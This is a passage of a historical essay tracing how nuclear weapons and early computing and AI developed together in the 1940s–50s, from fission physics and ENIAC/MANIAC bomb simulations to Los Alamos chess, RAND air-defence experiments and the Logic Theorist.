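# The 1950s origins of AI alongside nuclear weapons, and why both came to be framed as existential threats

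## Nuclear weapons, electronic computers and AI: terms and dates to 1965

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from changes in atomic nuclei. Both took shape between the early 1940s and the late 1950s, largely in the United States. Some of the first electronic computers ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The American military paid for much of the early work on both AI and nuclear weapons, and a few people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, contributed to both.

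In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war. By 1955 eminent physicists were already warning in public that hydrogen bombs might kill everyone, but comparable warnings about intelligent machines at the time seem to have come from a handful of writers.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Every atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons at its centre. When a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235 (a rare form of uranium) or plutonium, the nucleus can split in two. Physicists call this fission. Each split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A chain reaction is a process like this, in which each event triggers more events of the same kind.

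Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, k. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. Reactor operators hold k at 1, while bomb designers want it well above 1 for about a millionth of a second.

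For uranium-235 in a bomb, Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, take an average of about 2.5 neutrons from each fission and assume that about 0.5 go to waste, by escaping or by being absorbed without causing a split. That leaves k at roughly 2. Starting from N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

The physicist Robert Serber worked through the case of k = 2 in April 1943, in lectures to new staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to the lecture notes by Serber and Condon (1943), a single neutron needs about 80 doublings to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, which would release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Each generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a microsecond. Ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand, so 99.9 per cent of the energy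 comes in the last ten generations. If k were 0.9, a million neutrons would fall to about 220 over 80 generations.

The value of k depends mostly on how many neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, and a large lump has less surface for its mass than a small one. The amount of uranium at which k reaches 1 is the critical mass. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) gives it as 52 kilograms for uranium-235. Squeezing the metal, or wrapping it in a shell that reflects neutrons back, lowers the figure.

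Critical mass makes a fission bomb possible but also limits its size, because every piece of fuel has to stay below the critical mass until the moment of firing. Once the reaction starts, the core heats up and swells, neutrons escape more easily, and k drops below 1 again. Reed notes that an expansion of about one centimetre is enough to stop the reaction in a core of two critical masses. The Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kilograms of uranium. A Los Alamos study, *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, puts its yield at about 15 kilotons, a kiloton being the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. At Glasstone and Dolan's rate of 57 grams of fuel split per kiloton, less than one kilogram of the uranium split.

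### Why a hydrogen bomb can be a thousand times stronger

Fusion is the joining of two light nuclei into a heavier one, which also releases energy. The usual fuel is a heavy form of hydrogen, such as deuterium. Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, as the Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* explains, so they fuse only if driven together very hard. A hydrogen bomb is a weapon that uses a fission explosion to produce the temperatures of tens of millions of degrees needed to ignite fusion. Lilienthal (1949) compared the fission bomb to a "match" in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum from the US Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman. "Super" was the name for the early designs.

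Fusion fuel can release a little over three times as much energy per pound as fission fuel. By Glasstone and Dolan's figures, a pound of deuterium that fuses completely gives the energy of 26,000 tons of TNT, against 8,000 tons for a pound of uranium that splits completely. The rest of a hydrogen bomb's advantage comes from the quantity of fuel it can hold. Deuterium has no critical mass and stays inert until heated, so a designer can keep adding more. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the commission, concluded that once the ignition problem was solved, only the means of delivery would limit the size of the explosion. The panel's majority spoke of 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs.

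A thousand Hiroshimas is 15 megatons, or 15 million tons of TNT. In theory, about 580 pounds of deuterium, which several people could lift, would supply that much energy. Real weapons burn only part of their fuel and typically get around half their energy from uranium split by the fusion neutrons, so the figure conveys only the scale. The prediction proved correct. The American Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954 produced 15 megatons, although its designers had expected five or six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, according to The National Interest's *Castle Bravo*.

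The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than the energy it releases. In his 1943 lectures, Serber took the radius of blast damage to grow with the cube root of the energy. A thousandfold increase in energy thus gives ten times the radius and a hundred times the area, and a hundredfold increase gives about 22 times the area. This agrees with the advisory committee's range of 20 to 100 times the area of damage. One such bomb could wreck any city on Earth, but blast from even a large arsenal would leave most of the planet's surface untouched. Anyone arguing that hydrogen bombs could kill everybody needed another mechanism. In the mid-1950s the usual one was fallout, the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion, which wind can carry far beyond the reach of the blast.

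### Stored programs, cybernetics and "artificial intelligence"

ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army during the Second World War, calculated far faster than any person. But operators had to set up each new problem by moving cables and switches, which could take days.

A stored-program computer avoids this by holding its instructions in the same memory as its data. The memory is like a row of numbered boxes. Box 1 might hold an instruction to add the number in box 20 to the number in box 21, and box 2 an instruction to go back to box 1 if the total is still under 100. The machine fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next one. To change the task, the operator loads different contents into the boxes. Because instructions are also stored as numbers, one program can write or alter another. Von Neumann set out the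 design in a draft report in June 1945, drawing on work with ENIAC's engineers, and a small machine at the University of Manchester ran the first stored program in 1948. The result was a general-purpose machine that, given the right programs, could both calculate the path of a shock wave through a bomb and play chess.

Cybernetics was a different approach to machines and minds, and for some years the better known one. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the name from the Greek word for a steersman and used it as the title of a 1948 book. He used it to mean the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off; a person reaching for a cup keeps correcting the hand's movement in much the same way.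 Wiener came to the subject partly through wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 funding request by four researchers, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They asked for support for ten men to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The term therefore referred to a research programme rather than an existing machine. The proposed topics included language, networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thought. The researchers conceded that the computers of the day might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they considered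 the major obstacle to be "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

The list included self-improvement. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, that some schemes for it existed, and that the question deserved study. They gave it three sentences and did not suggest that it might be dangerous. Ten years later, the British statistician I. J. Good based an argument about runaway machine intelligence on the same possibility. His reasoning uses the same arithmetic as k, because the process sustains itself if each machine can design a better one.

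Academic politics had some influence on the choice of name. McCarthy later said he had wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him, a remark that the encyclopedia entry *Dartmouth workshop* repeats. This is a recollection, and the proposal itself does not mention Wiener or cybernetics.

### The two histories side by side

The nuclear dates here come mainly from ICAAD's *Chronology*, the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* and *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (1994), and the lists kept by Atomic Archive and Scientific American (2009).

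| Year | Nuclear weapons | Computing and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann carry out the experiments that reveal fission | Claude Shannon publishes his application of logic to switching circuits |
| 1942 | 2 December: Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction | |
| 1943 | The Los Alamos laboratory opens | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts describe nerve cells as logical switches |
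| 1945 | 16 July: first atomic test, in New Mexico; 6 and 9 August: US aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki | June: von Neumann's draft report on the stored-program computer |
| 1946 | The United States tests atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll | February: the US Army unveils ENIAC |
| 1948 | | June: first stored program runs, at Manchester; Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1949 | 29 August: first Soviet atomic test | May: the EDSAC computer at Cambridge runs its first program |
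| 1950 | 31 January: Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead | October: Alan Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" |
| 1952 | 1 November (31 October in Washington): the United States explodes "Mike", its first large fusion device, at 10.4 megatons | The MANIAC computer starts work at Los Alamos |
| 1953 | 12 August: the Soviet Union tests a bomb with a fusion component | IBM delivers its 701 computer to its first customers |
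| 1954 | 1 March: Castle Bravo, 15 megatons | January: IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation from Russian |
| 1955 | 9 July: Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 31 August: Dartmouth proposal |
| 1956 | | Dartmouth workshop; a chess program runs on MANIAC |
| 1957 | First Pugwash conference of scientists on nuclear dangers | Frank Rosenblatt describes the perceptron, a trainable network of artificial neurons |
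| 1958 | | The computers of SAGE, the American air-defence system, go into service |
| 1960 | February: first French atomic test | Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about machines that outrun human control |
| 1961 | October: Soviet test of 50 megatons | |
| 1963 | 5 August: the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty | |
| 1965 | | Good publishes his article on the "ultraintelligent machine" |

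Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. It warned about nuclear war, and Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. The Dartmouth proposal is dated 53 days later, but the close dates are weak evidence of a connection. None of the manifesto's eleven signatories was among the proposal's four authors. The manifesto responded to weapons that governments had already exploded, whereas McCarthy and his colleagues were seeking money for a summer of study.

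### Extinction, collapse, existential risk and framing

People who write about the end of the world often use one phrase for several outcomes. Human extinction is the death of every human being. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) reported expert opinion that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Collapse of civilisation is the breakdown of government, industry and trade across most of the world, with survivors who may eventually rebuild. A nuclear war that left scattered farming communities and no working cities would be an example. Existential risk covers any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed no one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002, and nobody in the 1950s used it in this sense.

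Even without the term "existential threat", writers at the time could distinguish human extinction from a disaster that the world might recover from. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto said that if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover in a few centuries, and it distinguished this from "universal death". Other texts are harder to classify. The majority of the General Advisory Committee called the hydrogen bomb a possible "weapon of genocide" and, a few lines later, a "threat to the future of the human race", which could equally mean extinction or a ruined future for the survivors.

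Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it defines the problem, its cause and the remedy. The papers that reached Truman in November 1949 contain a clear example. Two members of the advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, saw a weapon without limits whose existence endangered humanity, and they favoured an international pledge not to build it. Gordon Dean, one of the atomic energy commissioners, saw the danger of a Soviet monopoly. He wanted secret talks with Moscow on controls and, if those failed, an American bomb. The three men did not disagree about the physics. A frame can gain or lose support without any change in the facts, so the dates on which people began to describe the bomb, and later AI, as a threat to the species need as much checking as the dates of the machines.

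Eight episodes between 1942 and 2026 are relevant to two questions. How far did nuclear weapons and AI develop together, beyond sharing a decade and some computers? Who called each a threat to humanity, when, and on what grounds?

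## The computers built for the hydrogen bomb, and the chess program one of them ran

The designers of the first atomic bombs did their arithmetic on desk calculators and punched-card office machines. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) describes a group of 25 people at Los Alamos, some of them the wives of scientists, who split calculations into parts and checked the answers at set points. On the punched-card machines, one problem at first took about three months. From early 1945 the physicists also had enough uranium and plutonium to measure critical masses directly by experiment, according to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021).

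Fusion in a hydrogen bomb needed temperatures that no laboratory could produce, and physicists had no fusion counterpart to Fermi's Chicago reactor, where they had approached a fission chain reaction slowly and safely. Galison argues in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* that numerical modelling was therefore the only way to study the bomb's design short of exploding one.

### The Super on ENIAC, 1945–46

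The physicist Edward Teller had led the wartime work on the Super. In his design, a fission bomb would heat one end of a mass of deuterium, and fusion would then spread through the rest. The fusion would keep spreading only if the burning fuel produced heat faster than it lost it, and nobody knew whether it would.

Von Neumann was a consultant to Los Alamos and to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, which was funding ENIAC to compute artillery tables. Early in 1945 he asked two Los Alamos physicists, Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, to prepare a fusion problem for the unfinished machine. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Metropolis (1987) recalled that von Neumann persuaded the Army by arguing that such a problem would test ENIAC more thoroughly than artillery tables could. This hydrogen bomb calculation became the first real problem ENIAC ran.

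*Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) dates the run to late 1945 and the first weeks of 1946. *From Mars to Minerva* (Seidel, 1996) places it in the autumn of 1944, which cannot be right, because ENIAC was not ready for testing until November 1945. Metropolis, Frankel and a third physicist, Anthony Turkevich, computed a one-dimensional model of ignition, in which conditions in the fuel could vary only along a single line. By Seidel's account, even this took up 95 per cent of the machine's capacity. ENIAC could not handle a full treatment of how the fuel moved, how energy spread through it and what the neutrons did.

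The team used more than a million punched cards and presented the results at a secret meeting in Los Alamos in April 1946. Metropolis remembered the conclusion as "guarded optimism" that a fusion weapon was feasible. The classified report of the meeting compared the expected explosions with the eruption of Krakatoa and the San Francisco earthquake. Those were regional disasters, whereas by 1949 physicists were describing a threat to the whole species.

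The calculation showed only that a heavily simplified Super might burn, and the optimism about a real one turned out to be misplaced. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition problem largely by hand and found that Teller's design would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than he had assumed. The following year Ulam and Teller proposed a different design, in which the fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel before igniting it. The device the United States exploded in November 1952 worked on that principle.

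### One neutron's life on punched cards

Ulam had been at the 1946 meeting, and ENIAC's speed gave him an idea. The odds of winning a game of solitaire are too hard to calculate mathematically, but you can estimate them by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. Neutrons inside a bomb posed a similar problem, because physicists knew the odds of each event but there were too many possible sequences of events to add up. Ulam and von Neumann proposed simulating a sample of neutrons one at a time, using random numbers to settle each event. Metropolis named this the Monte Carlo method, partly after an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives to go gambling. Fermi had done much the same in Rome in the 1930s with a small adding machine, but hadn't published it.

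Von Neumann set out a plan for the bomb problem in a letter of 11 March 1947. He treated the bomb as a set of concentric shells, so four numbers were enough to describe a neutron: its distance from the centre, its direction relative to the radius, its speed and the time. Each punched card recorded one neutron's state at one moment.

The key rule concerns distance. If a neutron travels λ centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus, the chance that it gets as far as d without a collision is e^(−d/λ). Setting that chance equal to a random number x between 0 and 1, and solving for d, gives

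d = −λ × ln x

Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a neutron starts at the centre of a uranium sphere with a radius of 8 cm, and that λ is 3 cm. Of every 100 collisions, 75 make the neutron bounce, 20 cause fission and 5 absorb it. A fission releases two or three new neutrons with equal probability. Six random numbers might then produce this history:

| Random number | What it settles | Result |
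|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Distance to the first collision | −3 × ln 0.35 = 3.1 cm. The surface is 8 cm away, so the collision happens inside |
| 0.41 | Type of collision | Below 0.75, so the neutron bounces |
| 0.85 | New direction | 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, the cosine of its angle to the outward radius. The surface is now 5.5 cm away along its path |
| 0.22 | Distance to the second collision | −3 × ln 0.22 = 4.5 cm, still inside |
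| 0.88 | Type of collision | Between 0.75 and 0.95, so fission |
| 0.63 | Number of new neutrons | Above 0.5, so three |

Each of the three new neutrons then gets its own random numbers. They start 7.1 cm from the centre, so one that heads straight outwards has only 0.9 cm to go. If its first random number is 0.50, its distance is 2.1 cm and it escapes.

The real program was more detailed. It allowed up to four new neutrons from a fission, and its table of odds had 160 entries for different materials, speeds and types of collision. It also made its own random numbers, by squaring a long number and keeping the middle digits. In a four-digit example, 5772 squared is 33315984, so the next number is 3159, and the one after that is 9792. Such a sequence is not truly random, and von Neumann acknowledged that it must eventually repeat, but generating it was much faster than reading random numbers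 from cards.

ENIAC followed each neutron until it escaped, was absorbed, caused a fission or reached a fixed time called a census, then punched a card. Operators sorted the cards into three trays: one for neutrons that had escaped or been absorbed, one for fissions and one for neutrons still moving at the census. They fed the fission cards back in until every descendant had also escaped, been absorbed or reached the census. If 100 neutrons at one census became 130 at the next, the chain reaction was growing by 30 per cent per interval; if they became 80, it was dying out. The operators then copied or discarded cards to bring the deck back to 100 for the next interval. Because the count depended partly on chance, designers needed many neutron histories to trust it, and halving the typical error took four times as many.

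Klara von Neumann, John's wife, did much of the programming. Her formal training in mathematics had ended at an English boarding school, and she compared the work to "a very amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle". In April 1948 she and Metropolis took the program to Aberdeen. They made their first successful production run on 17 April, started in earnest on 28 April and finished by 10 May. John von Neumann reported in a letter to Ulam that the machine had been productive for about half of ten sixteen-hour days, had completed 160 census cycles on seven problems and had punched over 20,000 cards. Nearly forty years later, Metropolis gave the number of problems as nine, but the letter is better evidence.

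These runs were about fission weapons, although people often describe them as hydrogen bomb work. Haigh and colleagues rely on the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, who had access to classified Los Alamos reports and found that all of the laboratory's Monte Carlo work on ENIAC in 1948 and 1949 concerned fission. The spring run was mainly a check of the technique. A second run that autumn dealt with actual weapon designs, but one of its problems contained an error. Carson Mark, who headed the Theoretical Division, complained that ENIAC had "not advanced beyond an experimental stage" for serious work.

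### Why historians call it the first modern program

Before the April run, Metropolis and others converted ENIAC so that it no longer needed rewiring for each problem. Instead, it read a list of numbered instructions from its function tables, which were banks of switches that held digits. Haigh and colleagues call the Monte Carlo program the first ever run in the "modern code paradigm". In this paradigm, a program consists of coded instructions at numbered addresses, can jump to a different instruction depending on a result, and can loop through tables of data. The Monte Carlo program also generated random numbers with a subroutine, a block of instructions that the main program could call from more than one place. The autumn version had about 840 instructions.

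The Manchester machine ran its first program two months later. It was the first stored-program computer in the usual sense, because it could change its program while running. ENIAC could only read its instructions, and a person had to turn switches to change them. But ENIAC's bomb simulation was the first program to run with a structure that a programmer today would recognise.

### The Princeton machine, MANIAC and the test of November 1952

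Meanwhile, von Neumann was building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton. He began the project in 1945 with money from the Army, the Navy and the institute, and the Atomic Energy Commission later helped pay to complete it. His group published the design and sent working drawings to five other centres. *Military Roots* (Flamm, 1988) lists the resulting copies, including MANIAC at Los Alamos and JOHNNIAC at the RAND Corporation, as well as unofficial versions in Sweden, Israel and Moscow.

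The IAS machine and MANIAC were separate computers, though writers often treat them as one. The Nuclear Museum's *Computing and the Manhattan Project* (2014), for example, captions a photograph from the Princeton institute's archive as showing Oppenheimer and von Neumann with "the MANIAC computer". The IAS machine was complete in 1951, but the institute did not publicly dedicate it until June 1952, which may be why some accounts give the later year. MANIAC, which Metropolis built, began running at Los Alamos in early 1952. It started as a copy of the IAS machine, but its memory and other parts ended up so different that programs written for one could not run on the other. Foster Evans of Los Alamos therefore had to complete one calculation in Princeton, even though MANIAC was by then working at Los Alamos. MANIAC II replaced the original in 1957. Mark Wells, who programmed both MANIACs, gives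 that date in the history by Lazarus and colleagues, while Seidel gives 1954.

Metropolis told Wells that he had picked the name MANIAC partly in the hope of ending silly acronyms. The machine carried out about 10,000 instructions a second, and its main memory held 1,024 numbers. Simulations of implosion that had taken months on punched cards took a few days on the MANIAC.

Electronic computers helped the designers check and refine "Mike", the fusion device exploded on 1 November 1952, but it would be an exaggeration to say that MANIAC made the hydrogen bomb possible. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer in Princeton, later recalled that a Los Alamos team ran a large fusion calculation on the IAS machine day and night for about sixty days in the summer of 1951. Two of MANIAC's users wrote in 1957 that it had "played an important part in thermonuclear calculations". But MANIAC had been running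 for less than a year when Mike exploded, and the laboratory was also using borrowed time on the government's SEAC computer in Washington and on commercial UNIVAC machines. The idea of compressing the fuel also predates MANIAC.

The calculations were rougher than their later reputation suggests. Roger Lazarus, who estimated bomb yields at Los Alamos in the 1950s, multiplied the computer's answer by a correction he called the "fudge function", based on how far earlier predictions had missed. When his group moved a program to a new computer, they found that one adjustment in the old version was wrong by a factor of 16. They kept the error because correcting it would have spoiled the agreement with past tests. Faster arithmetic also could not make up for incorrect physics. Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute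 almost nothing.

### Los Alamos chess, 1956

Scientists at Los Alamos also used MANIAC for problems unrelated to weapons, including the genetic code and prime numbers. In 1956 Ulam, Wells, Paul Stein, James Kister and William Walden programmed it to play a reduced form of chess. The board had 36 squares instead of 64, and each side had six pawns. There were no bishops, so the players called it "anti-clerical" chess. Pawns could not advance two squares on their first move, and there was no castling.

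The program looked two moves ahead for each side. It went through its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves and the replies to those, and then scored the resulting positions. The score combined material (the value of the pieces on the board) with mobility (the number of legal moves available to them). A pawn was worth eight legal moves, so a line of play that won a pawn but gave up five legal moves came out three points ahead. The program assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine, and chose the move with the best outcome on that assumption.

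According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023), Stein and Ulam shrank the game because a smaller board left about half as many choices at each step, which cut the number of four-step sequences by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A move took about 10 minutes. A later analysis, *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved*, gives an average of 12 minutes and adds that a move in full chess would have taken around two hours, on a machine that broke down about every five hours.

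MANIAC played three games that Stein and Ulam wrote up for *Chess Review*:

- In the first it played both sides, and the programmers used the clumsy result to adjust the scoring.
- In the second it faced Martin Kruskal, a Princeton physicist and strong player, who started without a queen to make the game more even. Kruskal won in 38 moves.
- In the third it beat a laboratory assistant in 23 moves. She or he had learned the rules the week before, specifically for the experiment.

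The later analysis repeats the claim, based on that third game, that this was the first time a computer beat a person at a game of skill. But the loser was a novice playing a cut-down game, and Wells judged the program about equal to a beginner who had played half a dozen games. Special-purpose machines had already beaten people at simpler games; one called Nimatron defeated visitors to the New York World's Fair at Nim in 1940. MANIAC's chess program wasn't the first either, since Dietrich Prinz had run one at Manchester in 1951 that solved problems with checkmate in two moves. MANIAC did play an early, perhaps the first, complete game of a chess-like kind between a person and an electronic computer.

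A later analysis of the second game used several centuries' worth of processor time to prove that after Kruskal's opening move, MANIAC's side could have forced a win in 21 moves. MANIAC could not search far enough ahead to find that win.

The people in the room spoke of MANIAC as if it had a mind. Kruskal, surprised by one move, muttered "I wonder why he did that?" Stein and Ulam wrote that it had "deliberated" for 20 minutes before giving up its queen. When Kruskal delivered checkmate, the machine made an illegal move. The programmers had not programmed it to resign, so it kept repeating a short loop of instructions. Repeated use of the same spots in its electrostatic memory could disturb what was stored nearby, and here it corrupted the program and broke the loop. Wells later joked that you might call that a learning program. These accounts are amused in tone throughout. Stein and Ulam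 thought master-level play was at least 20 years off, and a computer first earned a master's rating in 1981.

### What Klara von Neumann remembered

In one account, a member of this circle was alarmed by both the bomb and computers on the same night. Klara von Neumann wrote it in a memoir after her husband John's death in 1957. She never published the memoir, but the historian George Dyson printed passages from it in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012). She recalled that John came home from Los Alamos early in 1945, slept for twelve hours and then began to talk extremely fast. He said that he and his colleagues were creating a "monster" that would change history, if there was any history left, but that scientists would be wrong not to do what they knew was feasible. He then talked about computing machines and their future, and became so agitated that she suggested sleeping pills and a strong drink.

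The story is plausible, but it has only one witness, who wrote it down more than a decade later, when hydrogen bombs and computers were both familiar. In early 1945 ENIAC was not yet working and no one had tested an atomic bomb, so the "monster" was the fission bomb. The remark about history ending is also about weapons, so it would be a stretch to read the passage as a prediction that machines would wipe people out. Von Neumann's 1955 essay about the dangers of technology is firmer evidence of what he thought. So is the remark about a "singularity" that Ulam attributed to him, though it calls for more caution.

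### Would computers have come as fast without the bomb?

Metropolis thought that bomb research had started the computer age. He and Francis Harlow titled their history *Computing & Computers: Weapons Simulation Leads to the Computer Era*. But he had built MANIAC, so he was not a neutral judge, and the order of events counts against his claim.

Flamm traces the first electronic computers to military needs other than the bomb. British codebreakers had Colossus working in 1943 and ten of an improved model by the end of the war. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and its engineers had settled the design by June 1944, before von Neumann joined their discussions. Whirlwind, the most expensive American computer project of the late 1940s, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a flight simulator for the Navy. All of these machines would probably have existed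 without the bomb.

It is much harder to imagine computers developing as quickly without the armed forces. When a group of Navy codebreakers wanted to start a computer company after the war, seventeen firms declined to invest. IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers and entered the business with the 701 only after the Korean War brought government orders. By 1950 the federal government was spending roughly $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development, by Flamm's estimate, and only part of that was for nuclear weapons.

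The case that the bomb drove computing is stronger for what came next. Seidel credits the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories with driving a hundredfold increase in computing power during the 1950s. The laboratories always wanted the fastest machine and could pay for it before anyone knew whether it would work. IBM designed its STRETCH computer for Los Alamos, and the project's manager later testified that he could not recall considering any other customer able to support the development at the time. STRETCH missed its speed target, but many of its innovations went into the System/360, IBM's general-purpose line of the 1960s. Monte Carlo simulation, which spread from Los Alamos into most of the sciences, owes even more to weapons work.

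So without the bomb, electronic computers would probably have appeared at about the same time, but the fastest scientific machines, and their use to simulate nature, would have come later. How much later depends on whether the bomb's indirect effects are counted. For example, Whirlwind was close to losing its funding when the Air Force took it over around 1950 out of fear of Soviet bombers, which could be carrying atomic weapons after August 1949.

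## Air defence, RAND and the Dartmouth workshop

Fear of Soviet bombers rescued Whirlwind and also led to the funding of the laboratory where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, met in 1952. Newell had already seen atomic bombs explode in 1946, as a young sailor on a ship that took scientists to the Bikini tests. Afterwards he mapped the radiation over the atolls. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) traced Newell's decision to become a scientist to this job.

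### Paper radar behind a billiard hall

The Air Force had set up the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, to study intercontinental war. In 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist who advised RAND, proposed studying how groups of people work with machines under stress. Kennedy built a near-copy of the air-defence station at Tacoma, Washington, with two other psychologists and Newell, who had left a graduate course in mathematics at Princeton. RAND was short of space, so they put it in a room behind the Santa Monica Billiard Room, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company that grew out of this laboratory.

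In a real station, the crew watched blips on radar screens, decided which aircraft might be hostile and sent up fighters to meet them. RAND had no equipment for putting false blips on a screen, so Newell and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used an IBM calculator that took its instructions from punched cards. It worked out where every aircraft would be at thirty-second intervals, and a printer marked the positions in 1s and 8s on a continuous strip of paper. The paper moved forward every thirty seconds through a box lit from behind, in imitation of a radar sweep. The mark for an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour had to appear two and a half miles further on each time. A two-hour exercise for a small station took more than a million calculations.

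*The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, records that a crew of 28 college students manned the station from February to June 1952, and that three military crews had taken their place by the summer of 1954. *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) reports that the crews learned to handle several times as much work as at the start by picking out the important information and taking shortcuts in processing it. The men took the exercise so seriously that some had bad dreams about bombers getting through, and an officer who broke his leg during a simulated attack came back the next day in a cast.

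An 8 on the printed paper was part of an aeroplane, not the number eight. Simon wrote that Newell and Shaw learned from the maps, as he did when he heard about them, that even a primitive computer could do more than arithmetic, because it could arrange symbols that stood for other things. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, tell the same story. But these accounts date from about forty years later, when Newell was famous for his work on symbols. His RAND paper from the time, *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II* (1955), discusses how to build an artificial setting that researchers can control well enough to get useful data. The radar maps probably led Newell, Shaw and Simon to adopt an idea that already existed. *Military Roots* points out that Turing had described a theoretical machine that processed symbols of any kind in 1936. By 1950, both he and Shannon had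 described ways for a computer to play chess.

In the autumn of 1954, Oliver Selfridge came to RAND and described a program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Newell called the talk his "conversion experience" and decided to spend his career simulating human thought. Simon dates the talk to September, but Laird and Rosenbloom date it to a Friday in mid-November. Selfridge worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had founded in 1951 to develop air defences.

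Work unrelated to air defence also influenced Newell and Simon. As a student at Stanford, Newell took every course that the mathematician George Polya taught. Polya's book *How to Solve It* was about heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. Simon came to the subject from studying how managers make decisions. He published a book on their decision-making, *Administrative Behavior*, in 1947, before he worked for RAND.

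### The Logic Theorist

Early in 1955 Newell moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon and study for a doctorate in industrial management at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. RAND kept him on its payroll until 1961. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with JOHNNIAC, RAND's copy of von Neumann's Princeton computer. The three men planned a chess program, switched to geometry and then settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*. The work, whose first volume appeared in 1910, was Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms.

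The program they wrote, the Logic Theorist, received five of these axioms and some definitions. The letters in them stand for any statement, "∨" means "or", "¬" means "not", and "→" means "if … then". Three of the entries are enough to follow the examples below:

| Number in *Principia* | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (A ∨ A) → A | If "A or A" is true, then A is true |
| 1.3 | B → (A ∨ B) | If B is true, then "A or B" is true |
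| 1.01 (definition) | P → Q means ¬P ∨ Q | "If P then Q" means "either not P, or Q" |

One way to find a proof is to start from the axioms and derive everything that follows until the theorem turns up, but almost all of the results would be useless. The Logic Theorist started from the theorem and worked backward, using three main methods:

- **Substitution:** it looked for a known formula that would turn into the theorem if other statements replaced its letters.
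- **Detachment:** it looked for a known formula of the form "A → the theorem". If it found one, it only had to prove A.
- **Chaining:** for a theorem of the form P → R, it looked for a known formula Q → R. If it found one, it only had to prove P → Q.

Detachment and chaining each replaced the original problem with a new one, and the program then applied the same methods to that. Theorem 2.08, P → P, shows how this can work:

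1. No substitution in the axioms gives P → P.
2. Axiom 1.2, with P in place of A, reads (P ∨ P) → P. It ends in P, as the theorem does.
3. By chaining, the program therefore only needs to prove P → (P ∨ P).
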